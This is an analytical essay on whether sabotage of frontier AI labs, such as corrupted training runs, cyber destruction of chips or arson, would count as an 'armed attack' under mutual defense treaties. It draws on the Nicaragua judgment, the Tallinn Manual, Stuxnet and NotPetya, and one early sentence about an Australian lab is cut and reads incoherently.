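Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed the ANZUS treaty in 1951. In 2011, American and Australian ministers agreed to "consult together" after a cyberattack that threatened either country's territorial integrity, political independence or security (U.S. State Department, *U.S.-Australia Ministerial Consultations 2011 Joint Statement on Cyberspace*, 2011). A senior American defense official put this more strongly, saying that the treaty "applies to cyber space" (Stewart, *Cyber threats added to US-Australia defense treaty*, 2011).

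The 2011 statement promises only a meeting and does not call a cyberattack an armed attack, which is why Bosack could describe the 2019 pledge to Japan as the first guarantee of its kind in any US bilateral alliance.

In *Australia-New Zealand Leaders' Meeting 2024*, Albanese and Luxon (2024), the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand, affirmed that a cyberattack on either country could be an armed attack under ANZUS. They would decide case by case. Luxon told reporters that it would take a "pretty severe cyberattack" (RNZ, *Christopher Luxon and Anthony Albanese discuss cybersecurity, 501s and AUKUS pillar two*, 2024). The United States, the third party to the treaty, did not join the statement and is not bound by it, though it has most of the alliance's military power. It also suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in 1986 in a dispute over nuclear ships. An Australian lab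 therefore has a clearer statement from New Zealand than from the United States.

The American treaties with the Philippines and South Korea largely follow the ANZUS formula, but even their consultation clauses are narrow. Under the Philippine treaty, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1953), the parties consult when an "external armed attack" threatens one of them. A corrupted training run might not be enough to trigger even consultation.

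The U.S. Department of Defense and the Philippine Department of National Defense partly addressed this in *The United States and the Republic of the Philippines Bilateral Defense Guidelines* (2023). They agreed to consult regularly on security matters and to discuss what would count toward an armed attack. They also agreed to take account of AI and of "gray-zone" tactics, meaning hostile acts that stop short of war.

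The European Union's clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, is worded much more strongly. If a member is the victim of "armed aggression on its territory", the others owe it aid and assistance "by all the means in their power". "Armed aggression" probably means the same as "armed attack", though it may look broader, because the French texts of both Article 42(7) and Article 51 of the UN Charter use *agression armée*. The clause leaves room for the policies of neutral members such as Ireland and Austria. It also confirms that NATO remains the foundation of defense for EU members that belong to it.

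France invoked Article 42(7), the EU's mutual defense clause, in November 2015, after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. All the other members promised support, and France then worked out with each government what it would give. Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft and a frigate to support the campaign against the Islamic State group, and more soldiers to Mali, where French troops were stretched. No EU body had to rule that an armed aggression had taken place. That could help France if someone attacked Mistral and one government blocked agreement in the North Atlantic Council. Britain has left the EU, so it could not use the clause if Google DeepMind were attacked.

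| Pact | Trigger | Place covered | Duty | Cyber statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANZUS (1951) | Armed attack in the Pacific area | The parties' home territory and Pacific islands; their forces, public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific | Act to meet the common danger, under each party's constitutional processes | US and Australia, 2011: consult. Australia and New Zealand, 2024: could be an armed attack |
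| US–Philippines (1951) | Armed attack in the Pacific area | As for ANZUS; the 2023 guidelines add "anywhere in the South China Sea" for forces, aircraft and public vessels | As for ANZUS | 2023 guidelines: threats may arise in cyberspace; no mention of a cyberattack as an armed attack |
| US–South Korea (1953) | Armed attack in the Pacific area | Territory under each party's administrative control, or that the other later recognizes as lawfully so | As for ANZUS | In 2023 the two governments agreed to discuss how the treaty applies in cyberspace |
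| EU Article 42(7) (in force since 2009) | Armed aggression | The member's territory | Aid and assistance by all means in the members' power | Governments have rehearsed the clause with cyber scenarios but have set no threshold |

Australia would have a duty to act if someone attacked a lab in San Francisco, because ANZUS covers each member's home territory. Japan would have no such duty under its own treaty with the United States. Australia invoked ANZUS after the attacks on the American mainland on September 11, 2001, the only time anyone has invoked one of the Pacific pacts.

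### Two American pledges in the Gulf

The United States has made two newer pledges that are not mutual defense treaties. One is the Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement, which it signed with Bahrain in September 2023. If Bahrain faces external aggression or the threat of it, senior officials from both countries must meet immediately to decide on a response, which may be economic, military or political. The agreement is binding under international law, but it mainly requires the two governments to meet. The president concluded it without the Senate's consent, so it lacks the political backing of a treaty. It was already in place when Iran struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain in March 2026.

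The US pledge to Qatar has less legal weight than a treaty, but it explicitly mentions critical infrastructure. President Trump issued it as an executive order on October 1, 2025, three weeks after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. Under the order, the United States will regard any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security, and will respond with all lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the American government. Qatar did not sign it and cannot enforce it, and any president can revoke it.

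The order's mention of "critical infrastructure" is still notable because none of America's Pacific defense treaties mentions infrastructure. If a company's data center in Qatar were attacked, the company could cite wording that a company in Japan lacks. However, the order does not define the phrase and still requires an armed attack, so corrupting a training run in Doha would be as hard to fit under the order as corrupting one in Tokyo would be to fit under Article V.

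### What Washington has been willing to name

The United States has repeatedly confirmed that Article V of its treaty with Japan applies to the Senkakus, a group of uninhabited islands that Japan administers and China claims. It did so in the joint statements of 2019 and 2024, among others. Washington can confirm this without taking a position on who owns the islands because Article V covers territory that Japan administers, regardless of who has sovereignty over it.

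The 1951 US–Philippine treaty covers armed forces, public vessels and aircraft "in the Pacific", but it was unclear whether that included the South China Sea or the coast guard. In May 2023, President Biden confirmed that it included both, according to the White House's *Investing in the Special Friendship and Alliance* (2023), and the two countries' defense guidelines repeated the point two days later. FPRI's *America and the Philippines Update Defense Guidelines* (2023) called such clarifications a practical change in American policy, made necessary by gray-zone situations that nobody could have imagined in 1951.

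The change is more political than legal, because the guidelines state that they create no rights or obligations under international law. Washington has also been selective about coverage, and has not confirmed that the Philippine treaty applies to any particular reef or island in the South China Sea.

The American statements about the Senkakus and Philippine ships concern territory that an ally governs and vessels that belong to a state. The United States could easily write a similar statement about frontier AI labs, but a private company's data center would be a new kind of thing for such a statement to cover. Naming one company's data center would also encourage other companies to ask for the same.

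There is no public sign that Washington has ever said a defense treaty covers an ally's AI lab. When the allies discuss AI, they usually focus on cooperation or the threat from hackers who use it. After President Trump met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, for example, VOA reported an agreement on using AI for scientific discovery. At the 2019 meeting, the ministers committed to safeguarding the alliance's technological advantage "from our adversaries at all times", but they made that promise in a fact sheet, under information security, and did not connect it to Article V.

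## What makes an attack an "armed attack"

Neither the defense treaties nor the UN Charter defines "armed attack", so lawyers rely mainly on a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, which held that only the gravest uses of force qualify.

### Five kinds of wrong

International law grades hostile acts by seriousness. *Aggregating Illegality*, an August 2026 essay in Just Security, draws on several legal scholars to arrange these acts in nested categories. Every act of aggression is an armed attack, every armed attack is a use of force, every use of force is an unlawful intervention, and every unlawful intervention violates sovereignty. None of these relationships holds in reverse. The examples below come from Nicaragua's 1986 case against the United States.

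| Wrong | Meaning | In the Nicaragua case | May other states respond with force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Interfering with a state's authority over its own territory | Unauthorized American flights over Nicaragua | No |
| Unlawful intervention | Coercing a state on matters it may decide freely, such as its political system | American money for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government | No |
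| Use of force | Violence against another state, including some forms of help to armed groups | American mining of Nicaraguan ports; arms and training for the contras | No, on the majority view |
| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | The judges found no armed attack by Nicaragua on its neighbors | Yes, if the victim asks |
| Aggression | The most serious breaches, such as invasion or bombardment, which the UN General Assembly listed in 1974 | The judges borrowed one clause of the 1974 definition | Yes, if the victim asks |

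An ally may use force in response to either an armed attack or aggression, so the difference between them matters little to it, but the difference between an armed attack and a lesser use of force matters a great deal.

### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s, the United States tried to weaken Nicaragua's left-wing government by funding, arming and training the contra rebels. Agents working for the CIA also raided oil installations and mined harbors. Washington called this collective self-defense of Nicaragua's neighbors, arguing that Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador and raiding Honduras and Costa Rica. The International Court of Justice therefore had to decide how serious an attack on one state must be before another may use force to defend it. The allies of a country with a sabotaged lab would have to answer the same question.

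The International Court of Justice (1986) distinguished armed attacks, "the most grave forms of the use of force", from less grave forms. The judges accepted that a state can commit an armed attack by sending irregular fighters across a border, if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack rather than "a mere frontier incident" had regular troops carried it out. Supplying weapons to rebels did not qualify, even when the flow of arms to El Salvador was at its peak. The judges had too little information about the raids on Honduras and Costa Rica to say whether they qualified, and rejected the American self-defense claim on other grounds as well.

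The comparison with regular troops is useful for judging covert sabotage because a disguise makes an attack harder to prove but no less grave. To judge how grave the fire at the AI company's building was, a lawyer can imagine that uniformed soldiers crossed the border and lit it.

The judges did not say how many deaths or how much damage would be enough to meet the standard of scale and effects, or whether heavy damage could make up for an absence of deaths. They also did not define a frontier incident, a term that usually suggests a patrol straying over a border and exchanging shots. The British judge Robert Jennings warned in his dissent that a strict definition would forbid victims to answer force with force even when the UN was failing to protect them.

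The threshold restricts allies more clearly than it restricts the victim. The judges held that states may not respond collectively with force to anything less than an armed attack, but they declined to decide what a victim may do alone. If someone destroyed chips at a French lab in a way that fell short of an armed attack, France could claim some freedom to respond that its allies would lack.

The judges also classed the American mining and the raids on oil installations as uses of force. A state can therefore break Article 2(4) of the UN Charter by secretly wrecking economic targets without sending an army. The judges did not rule on whether those acts also amounted to an armed attack on Nicaragua.

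### The American view

The United States has long rejected the idea that force must be especially grave before a state may defend itself. In *International Law in Cyberspace*, a speech he gave as the State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2012) said that self-defense "potentially applies against any illegal use of force". He added that the response must still be necessary and proportionate, so a small attack would not justify a large war. He acknowledged that other countries set a higher threshold for an armed attack.

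Koh's wording leaves some doubt about whether destroying the chips counts as an armed attack. In his next sentence he said there was no threshold for a use of "deadly force", and the overheated data center put nobody in danger. The American view may not cover damage to machines alone if he meant "deadly" as a limit, but if he used the word loosely, any unlawful force could be enough.

Few governments share this position. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, calls it "relatively isolated". Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, directed the *Tallinn Manual*, the best-known guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. NATO CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, a reference page from the research center that sponsored the manual, also calls the American position an outlier.

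The main argument for the American view is that a gravity threshold rewards an attacker who keeps each use of force small, because the victim can't respond with force no matter how many follow. Supporters of this view trust the requirements of necessity and proportionality to keep minor clashes from growing. But angry governments judge for themselves what is necessary and proportionate, and if allies may also join in after any unlawful use of force, a small clash could easily become a large one. The gravity threshold is crude, but it applies before anyone has responded with force.

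The broad view would also expand the United States' obligations under its own treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the State and Defense Departments hold that a cyberattack may trigger mutual defense obligations if it amounts to an armed attack. If every unlawful use of force counts as an armed attack, the United States owes its allies help far more often than they think they owe it to one another. Koh was describing a right to respond, and governments are usually more willing to claim broad rights than to accept duties of the same breadth.

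### When allies apply different thresholds

Suppose a cyber operation destroys thousands of chips at a French lab. French lawyers conclude it was an unlawful use of force but not an armed attack, while American lawyers conclude it was both. The French view would prevail, because other states may not use force in defense of a country that does not say it has suffered an armed attack. Japan's narrow definition would limit the US–Japan treaty in the same way.

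Suppose France does declare an armed attack and the United States agrees, but several other allies disagree. The United States could still help France without a decision by the North Atlantic Council, and both countries would regard that help as lawful. The allies that disagreed would regard an American strike on the saboteur as illegal, and could refuse to let American aircraft use their bases or airspace.

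If the lab were in California, the United States might ask for help after an event that most European lawyers consider too minor to be an armed attack. A European government that joined an armed response would then break the law as its own lawyers understand it, though it could still help in other ways. Different thresholds therefore do the most harm when an ally wants military help, and a rival planning sabotage can expect the dispute to delay that help.

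### How the Tallinn Manual applies the test to cyber operations

The 1986 case concerned guerrillas and naval mines. Cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 showed how unprepared lawyers were for such attacks. In 2009, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training center in Tallinn, invited independent experts to work out how existing law applied to them. The experts produced the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). An expanded edition with 154 rules, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, replaced it in 2017.

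The experts agreed that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects are grave enough, whatever the weapon. Under the test Schmitt describes, the operation must cross a border, be a use of force, and cause or be intended to cause grave harm. An operation that causes physical damage or injury is clearly a use of force, and if the damage or injury is significant, the harm is also grave enough. The experts could not agree on operations that cause no physical damage or injury, such as the corrupted training run.

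Koh makes a similar comparison with conventional weapons. His examples of cyber operations that count as force are causing a nuclear plant meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and making aircraft crash. All three would probably kill people, so they offer little guidance on an attack that only ruins chips.

Schmitt accepts "scale and effects" as a correct statement of the law but finds it "of little practical use". The standard identifies what to measure but not how much is enough. He expects governments to settle the threshold gradually, through what they do and what they claim the law allows.

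The manual has no binding force. According to its introduction, the experts wrote in a personal capacity, and the manual does not represent the views of NATO, the center or the governments that sponsor it. The experts had to agree unanimously on every rule, and they recorded their disagreements in the commentary. The Dutch foreign ministry brought together delegations from more than 50 states and international organizations to discuss drafts of the second edition, but only unofficially.

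The same experts wrote the manual's rules on force and self-defense for the first edition and approved the later changes to them. None of them worked at a Russian, Chinese or Iranian institution. After an attack on a lab, NATO governments would probably start from the manual, because it was written for their legal advisers. A rival accused of the sabotage could reject the manual's conclusions without breaking any promise.

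### Stuxnet

The nearest precedent for covert sabotage of a strategic technology program is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A security company in Belarus detected it in 2010. By then it had infected thousands of industrial control systems around the world, mostly without doing much harm, according to Opinio Juris' *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (2011). At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges, which spin uranium to enrich it, until some broke, while operators saw normal readings on their screens.

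The United States and Israel carried out the operation jointly, according to the press account in ICRC's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. It began under President George W. Bush with the code name Olympic Games, and President Obama accelerated it. In the summer of 2010, a programming error let the worm escape from Natanz onto the internet. Obama decided to continue even though his advisers could not say how much the Iranians knew, and newer versions of the worm followed. The last of these temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges.

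Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program ran as high as several years. An AI developer would regard even a few months' delay as a serious loss, so Stuxnet is an obvious model for a government that wants to slow a rival's lab without a war.

The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013). They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack. Some concluded that the damage to the centrifuges made it one, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defense against an imminent Iranian attack.

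Fidler (2013), a law professor, also thought the case for an armed attack was plausible. He considered the operation's means, effects, gravity, duration, intent and context. The attackers had built a sophisticated weapon to break specific machines at a specific site, and had apparently broken many of them. But there were no known deaths, about four-fifths of the centrifuges kept working, and Iran could replace the rest. Lawyers who give most weight to the attackers' purpose will tend to see an armed attack, while those who focus on the damage have more reason to doubt that it was one.

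The United States holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. If Stuxnet was an illegal use of force, then under that rule Iran had a right to respond with necessary and proportionate force. To deny that right, the United States would have to show that the operation was lawful or that its rule does not cover attacks on machines.

In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad played down the damage from Stuxnet, saying enemies had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Iran replaced broken machines and kept enriching uranium. It did not tell the Security Council that it had suffered an armed attack or was acting in self-defense. From late 2011, hackers working on behalf of the Iranian government flooded the websites of dozens of American banks with traffic. American officials suspected this was partly revenge for Stuxnet, but Iran did not admit responsibility.

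Iran's silence is only weak evidence about the law, because Iran had other reasons not to call the attack an armed attack. Its nuclear program was under UN sanctions, it did not want to advertise a security failure, and a formal claim of self-defense might have led to a war it would lose. But international custom develops partly from what states claim, and Iran had the best reason of any state to claim that destroying machines with code is an armed attack. Anyone who sabotages a data center in the same way could cite its failure to do so.

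Stuxnet also illustrates a problem with attacks that victims discover late. Self-defense is for stopping an attack, and force used after the danger has passed is retaliation. NATO CCDCOE's first manual uses a worm such as Stuxnet as its example of an attack whose cause or author may stay hidden for some time. Once the victim finds out, it may use force only if it reasonably expects further attacks. A government that learns of sabotage months later would have to show that the campaign is still going on, however bad the original damage was.

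### When small attacks add up

NATO leaders agreed in 2021 that cyber activities could together amount to an armed attack. Lawyers call this idea the accumulation of events. It has some support from the International Court of Justice. The court's judges considered in 1986 whether raids amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and considered a similar question in their 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, but they have never found that a series of attacks did.

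Just Security lists Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore among the states that accept that smaller cyberattacks can together count as an armed attack. Britain is more cautious. In a statement quoted by Defense One, it accepts that a pattern of cyber activities may add up to a wrongful act that justifies a response, but it does not call the pattern an armed attack.

The argument for accumulation has three premises.

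1. The attacks have the same author.
2. They are linked to one another.
3. Their combined effects are as grave as those of a single armed attack.

The first premise is weak because a careful saboteur will use different people each time. A hacking group might corrupt one training run and a hired arsonist might burn a building, connected only by who paid them. France accepts different actors if they act in concert. In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Paul Ducheine, a military lawyer at NATO's Defense College, goes further. He imagines three incidents on one day in 2031: a malicious phone update that disables payments and leads to riots, ransomware that causes a fatal train crash, and sabotage that cuts off power in Sweden.

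Ducheine doubts that any of the three would be an armed attack by itself. In his hypothetical, the North Atlantic Council combines the effects, the victims and the attackers, and invokes Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty. Under that approach, allies could count sabotage of Mistral in France together with sabotage of Google DeepMind in Britain. But Ducheine acknowledges that proving how the attackers are connected may be hard and will often take time. Proof of a shared aim would not be enough, since two rival states might each want to slow the same lab without coordinating.

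As for the second premise, nobody has settled how closely the attacks must be linked. Belgium requires "links in time, source, and cause", but governments have not said how far apart in time the attacks can be or how similar their targets must be. Marco Roscini, a legal scholar quoted by Just Security, points out that an attacker will probably try to stop the defender from seeing the attacks as one strategy. An AI lab is a good place to hide such a pattern because training runs also fail for innocent reasons. For the same reason, a frightened government could mistake a run of ordinary faults for a campaign of attacks.

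The third premise leaves open which incidents can count toward the total. A standard legal formula, which Ducheine quotes, refers to "a series of smaller related armed incidents". If a corrupted training run is not a use of force, four such runs may each be unlawful without together amounting to an armed attack. The Just Security article argues that accumulation is part of a general rule on state responsibility, under which a series of acts can be unlawful as a whole. It adds that the series must still meet the definition of the particular wrong, so the general rule does not remove the difficulty.

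More broadly, the lawyer Christian Tams has warned that combining effects could become an "open-ended license to use force", because a government with a long list of old grievances could always find enough to justify a strike. The requirement that further attacks be likely offers some protection, but little if the same government decides what is likely.

Accumulation is most convincing for a campaign of physical sabotage, in which every act is already a use of force. It is less convincing when a rival only corrupts a company's models. France holds that a minor cyber operation may count if it accompanies a physical operation that is itself an armed attack. A training run corrupted on the night of such a drone strike could therefore be part of that attack.

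### Applying the gravity test to the four cases

The corrupted run does not clearly pass even the test for a use of force. It damages no machines and injures nobody, and it would qualify only if lost data, time and money can count as grave harm.

The drone strike almost certainly qualifies as an armed attack. The General Assembly's list of acts of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, and wrecking a data center is the sort of damage the term "armed attack" was meant to cover. The case would be weaker if a drone hit only an empty parking lot, and would then depend on how much weight to give the damage the attacker intended.

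The cyber operation was a use of force because it physically destroyed the chips. Whether it was also an armed attack depends on how many were lost. A few overheated racks would not be enough. The loss of most of a large data center looks like the "significant" damage that Schmitt considers grave, and is arguably worse than Stuxnet, which temporarily disabled about a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. But the experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, and a government that didn't want a confrontation could cite their disagreement. One way to test its sincerity would be to ask whether it would have called the operation an armed attack if a bomb had destroyed the same chips in an empty building.

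The fire is hard to judge. If uniformed soldiers had set it, most governments would probably call it an armed attack. People died, but deaths alone do not make an incident an armed attack. In 2005, an international commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that local border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when people were killed. The fire differs from those clashes because a state deliberately sent agents deep into another country to burn a chosen building.

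European politicians have also condemned sabotage in very strong terms without treating it as an armed attack. In October 2025, the European Parliament called Russia's campaign state-sponsored terrorism, "even if" its acts fell below the threshold of an armed attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025). This wording leaves open whether any particular act crosses that threshold, and the Parliament has no say over Article 5.

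A single fire might therefore not count as an armed attack on the majority view, particularly if few people died and the arsonists thought the building was empty. It would be much more likely to count on the American view, because a fire that kills people is deadly force by any definition. Several such fires backed by the same state would make a strong case on either view, since accumulation would combine violent acts that are already uses of force.

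## Whether lost data, time and money can count

The corrupted training run loses the company months of work and a great deal of money, but it breaks no machines and hurts nobody. Governments that have published their views on cyberattacks mostly describe an armed attack in terms of deaths, injuries and wrecked property. Several accept that other harm could count, but they usually mean a national emergency, and one company's failed model is much less serious than that.

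### Five kinds of harm to a lab

Theft is legally the mildest kind of harm, though it may be the one labs fear most. A company whose model weights are copied loses only their secrecy. International law has no general rule against spying in peacetime, but the thief breaks the host country's criminal law, and the intrusion may also violate its sovereignty. In its 2019 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, the French defense ministry treats any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty. Such a breach is still far below an armed attack. Theft and sabotage can be hard to tell apart while they are happening, because an intruder who can copy files can often alter or delete them too.

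Temporary disruption, such as flooding a lab's servers with traffic for a day, comes a little closer to counting as an armed attack. France holds that a use of force is not an armed attack if its effects are limited or reversible. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (2024), a survey of national positions, Schmitt and Pakkam doubt that states would treat a temporary outage that caused only inconvenience as even a use of force, however deeply the attacker had penetrated the system.

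Lasting loss of function is more serious. Malicious code might permanently disable a lab's chips without melting them. Some governments count this as damage, according to Schmitt and Pakkam, which is understandable because the company has to buy new chips either way. Physical destruction, as in the attack on the cooling system, is the only kind of harm that every government accepts can be grave enough.

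Corrupted data is harder to classify because the machines still work and only their output is useless. Much depends on whether data can be "damaged" as a building can. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported in July that states still disagree about whether digital data is an "object" under international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct once a war has begun. Those rules define "attack" as an act of violence within a war, so an operation can meet that definition without being an armed attack that justifies self-defense.

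Under the rules that apply in wartime, Germany's definition of a cyberattack includes harmful effects on stored information but not the mere copying of data, so it would cover corrupting an AI model but not stealing a copy. France counts any operation that stops a system from doing its job, even temporarily, if the victim has to repair or reinstall something. Neither government has extended its wartime definition to self-defense, for which both require much graver harm.

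### What governments have published

By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued their own positions on international law in cyberspace, and ten more were covered only by a joint European Union declaration. These figures come from a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, summarized in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published no position. Digital Watch reported that the chair of a UN working group counted 32 countries and two regional groups with published positions worldwide.

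The table draws on the national statements that NATO CCDCOE has collected and on the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024).

| Government | Harm that can make a cyber operation an armed attack | Room for harm without physical damage |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage | Yes, including economic damage |
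| Singapore (2021) | Death, injury or destruction equivalent to a traditional armed attack | Yes, in limited circumstances, such as a long outage of critical infrastructure |
| Netherlands (2019) | Deaths, damage and destruction | Unsettled; very serious economic harm may be a use of force |
| Germany (2021) | Destruction of property, injury, death, serious territorial incursions | None named, but the strategic context counts |
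| United Kingdom (2018, 2021) | Effects equivalent to those of a conventional armed attack | In 2018 it mentioned attacks on essential medical services |
| United States (2021) | Death, injury or significant destruction | None named, but context and intent count |
| Japan (2021) | No examples in its statement on self-defense | None named |
| European Union (2024) | Scale and effects comparable to a conventional attack | Discussed only as a possible use of force |

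An attack that corrupted an AI company's model would be most likely to count as an armed attack if the company were in France. Schmitt and Pakkam call France the only state to have said unambiguously that economic harm alone can qualify. France's own examples are less clear. They include the failure of critical infrastructure and consequences that could "paralyse whole swathes of the country's activity", but the same sentence also mentions technological disasters and numerous victims, so it could be describing a catastrophe in which economic damage is one part. On either reading, Mistral would have to show that the loss of its model had hurt the whole country.

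In a letter reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, the Dutch government wrote that a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact might be a use of force. It noted only that states have not agreed on whether an operation that causes grave harm, but no deaths or physical damage, is an armed attack. Denmark and Norway also accept that economic harm could make an operation a use of force. Norway's examples include digital sabotage of a country's banking system and the destruction of vaccine stockpiles, both of which would affect far more people than a failed training run.

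The EU declaration comes close to describing a corrupted training run when it discusses the use of force. The member states recognized that altering how digital systems work can have "far-reaching adverse effects" even without physical damage. For an armed attack, however, they listed the extent of injury, death and damage to property, including digital infrastructure, among the relevant factors. The declaration doesn't change the members' own positions, including France's.

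Other governments use different wording that a company could cite. Italy would count disruption of critical infrastructure, and Ireland considers it possible for an armed attack to impair only digital systems, provided the scale is comparable to that of a conventional attack. Poland mentions "damage or destruction of property of significant value". A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is valuable, and a Polish lawyer could argue that its files are property, although Poland may well have meant physical property.

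Finland calls it obvious that an armed attack must cause death, injury or substantial material damage, but says the collapse of a country's financial system deserves further thought. Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that had ruled out economic harm altogether, and conversations with officials suggested that other states share France's worry about a devastating attack on the national economy. Yoram Dinstein, a scholar they quote, doubted that purely financial losses would be enough, but thought the case would be clearer if a country's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse.

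Kasper and Veersalu warn that a government that has not addressed a question has not agreed to anything, so the silence is weak evidence of support. They found that many allies would consider severe economic harm when deciding whether an operation was a use of force, which is the lower threshold.

The positions published by Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026 have not removed the doubt. Slovenia's definition of cyber activities includes those that affect only digital space, but the definition sets the paper's scope and does not lower the threshold for an armed attack. NATO's doctrine for cyber operations, which dates from 2020 and is under review, lists interference with functionality and the reversibility of the effects among the factors to consider. Reversibility makes an attack on most labs less likely to count as an armed attack, because a company that keeps clean copies of its data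 and earlier versions of its model can start again.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, hackers used an update to Ukrainian accounting software to release NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but scrambled data beyond recovery. It spread to companies around the world. The Danish shipping group Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. FedEx lost about $400 million, mostly through its European subsidiary TNT, and the American drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated worldwide losses at more than $10 billion.

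In February 2018, the United States, Britain and several other governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Moscow denied responsibility. American prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. No government whose companies had suffered called NotPetya an armed attack, including France, whose building materials company Saint-Gobain was among the victims. Two years after NotPetya, the French defense ministry wrote that no state had yet classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack, in the same document that allowed for economic damage.

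Merck's insurance policies excluded losses from war, so its insurers argued that NotPetya was a warlike act. A New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument in 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action. The judges were interpreting an insurance contract, so their ruling has no bearing on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but it shows how unnatural it seemed to describe even an attack by a foreign army's hackers as war.

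NotPetya is strong evidence that large private losses do not make governments invoke self-defense, but weaker evidence that the law forbids them to. The losses were spread across dozens of countries, and even Maersk's were only about 0.1% of Denmark's annual output. Outside Ukraine, much of the damage may have been accidental. Governments did not publicly name Russia until eight months after the attack, when force would have looked like revenge. Sabotage of an AI lab would be a better case for self-defense in that it would be deliberate and aimed at a single country, but the direct losses would probably be much smaller.

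### The same loss with two legal answers

Mistral's latest training run, which took roughly 5.8 million hours of chip time on 4,000 chips, gives a sense of those losses. Prices vary with the chip and the contract, so this example assumes that an hour of chip time costs $4 and that replacing a chip, with its share of the server, costs $50,000.

| Sabotage | Calculation | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|
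| Corrupted run | 5.8 million hours × $4 | About $23 million |
| 470 chips destroyed | 470 × $50,000 | About $23 million |
| All 4,000 chips destroyed | 4,000 × $50,000 | $200 million |

At these prices, the corrupted run costs the company as much as the destruction of 470 chips would. If chip time cost twice as much, the run would be equivalent to losing about 930 chips. These figures exclude salaries and lost sales, which could be large in either case.

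The legal answers differ even though the two losses are worth the same amount. Destroying 470 chips is a use of force. Most governments would probably say the damage was too small to be an armed attack, but the United States could call it one because it does not require force to be especially grave. The corrupted run may not be a use of force, because even governments that consider economic harm have in mind losses large enough to disrupt a national economy.

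The legal case can be weaker even when the loss is larger. If a bigger lab lost a two-month run on 100,000 chips, the wasted chip time would cost about $580 million at the same price. That is more than Maersk or FedEx lost to NotPetya, and nearly three times the cost of destroying all 4,000 chips in the smaller data center. Destroying the data center would still be much closer to an armed attack.

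There are reasons to accept this result. Investigators from other countries can inspect melted chips, but they must rely largely on the owner's word for what a ruined model would have been worth. Governments also often hurt one another's economies by lawful means. When states adopted the UN Charter, they understood that economic pressure was not force, and a rule based on money alone would blur that distinction. But Estonia has pointed out that the threshold for harmful effects can fall as societies become more digital. A country might one day suffer more from losing a model that its hospitals and banks use than from a bomb in an empty warehouse. This argument is stronger for a model already in service than for one still in training.

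### Whether losing the lead is grave enough

The wasted chip time understates what a rival hopes to gain by corrupting an AI training run. Some strategists fear that a short lead in AI could grow into lasting military dominance. If they are right, the country that hosts the lab might later lose its ability to defend itself, and the corrupted run could do more harm than an air raid on a port.

A government could build this argument from what its allies have published. Australia and New Zealand consider both the immediate damage and the further consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably expect when they decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force. Germany considers the "strategic context" and effects beyond cyberspace when it decides whether an armed attack has occurred. France has said that penetrating military systems to weaken its defenses could be a use of force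 even without physical damage. Corrupting the model might come close to that example if the French armed forces were waiting for it.

But states have not treated the loss of a future advantage as an armed attack. NATO CCDCOE has collected statements on self-defense from 22 governments, and none of them mentions AI or a lost technological lead. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, which delayed a strategic Iranian program, and Iran never claimed that it had suffered an armed attack.

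The harm is also remote and hard to measure. The *Tallinn Manual* suggests that states deciding whether an operation was a use of force would consider how severe, immediate, direct and measurable its effects were. A lost lead could be extremely severe, but it meets the other three criteria poorly. The host government would have to show that the model would have worked, that competitors would not have caught up anyway, and that the lead would have brought real power. Rival governments already disagree about the current capabilities of each other's labs, so they are unlikely to agree on what a lab would have achieved without the attack.

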